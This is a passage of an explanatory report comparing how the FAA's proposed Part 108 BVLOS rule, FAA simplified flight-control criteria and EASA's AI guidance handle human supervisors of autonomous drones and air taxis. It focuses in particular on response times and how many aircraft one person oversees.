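The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and step in "to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". They would not need a pilot certificate. Operators would need procedures for lost communications, and the FAA would consider plans to fly several drones at once case by case. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* says coordinators would also need five hours' experience with the model of drone they oversee, and another five every 12 months to stay current. The manufacturer would have to state how many drones one coordinator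 may oversee.

Neither summary mentions a response time, and a stated ratio would not by itself limit how long a drone waits for help.

The FAA's reasoning is close to the developers'. In a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), the agency wrote that the industry relies increasingly on technology instead of human intervention, partly because nobody is aboard to take control. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that many operators objected to limiting coordinators to high-level commands, saying this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop. Human intervention over a data link was never a reliable backstop for failures that leave only a few seconds to respond. The operators have a better case for slower problems near a power line or a building site, where a skilled pilot with direct control might find a solution that the available commands don't allow.

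Part 108 would not help Wisk because it does not allow drones to carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). The FAA has no general rule for passenger aircraft that fly themselves, so it agrees on requirements with each manufacturer case by case. Neogi and colleagues point out that existing airworthiness rules and standards assume a pilot who uses the aircraft as a tool. A safety analysis, for example, has to describe how the crew will respond to each failure. For an air taxi, someone has to decide how to describe that response when the crew is one person who is also supervising two other aircraft.

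Adams and Reese's *Simplified Flight Controls for Light Sport Aircraft and Beyond* describes FAA criteria for small aircraft in which the pilot controls only the flight path. The aircraft must prevent loss of control whatever the pilot does, and the pilot must have a quick and safe way to end the flight. A manufacturer can test the first requirement without assuming how fast anyone will react. If applied to air taxis, that requirement would cover most emergencies in the shortest time band, but not a wrong choice of destination.

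In Europe, EASA has published guidance on artificial intelligence instead of a rule for remote supervisors. Its 2024 concept paper sorts systems into three levels: those that assist a person, those that work with a person, and those that decide and act largely by themselves. The detailed guidance covers machine learning at the first two levels, and EASA built on it in a formal proposal in November 2025. An autonomous air taxi would belong at the third level, and much of the guidance would not apply if the taxi's software followed fixed rules instead of learning from data.

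The guidance does not set a response time either. Under it, developers should decide when the system explains itself to the user, taking into account how urgent the situation is. They would still have to work out how many seconds the user has and show in tests with real supervisors that the explanation arrives early enough to use.
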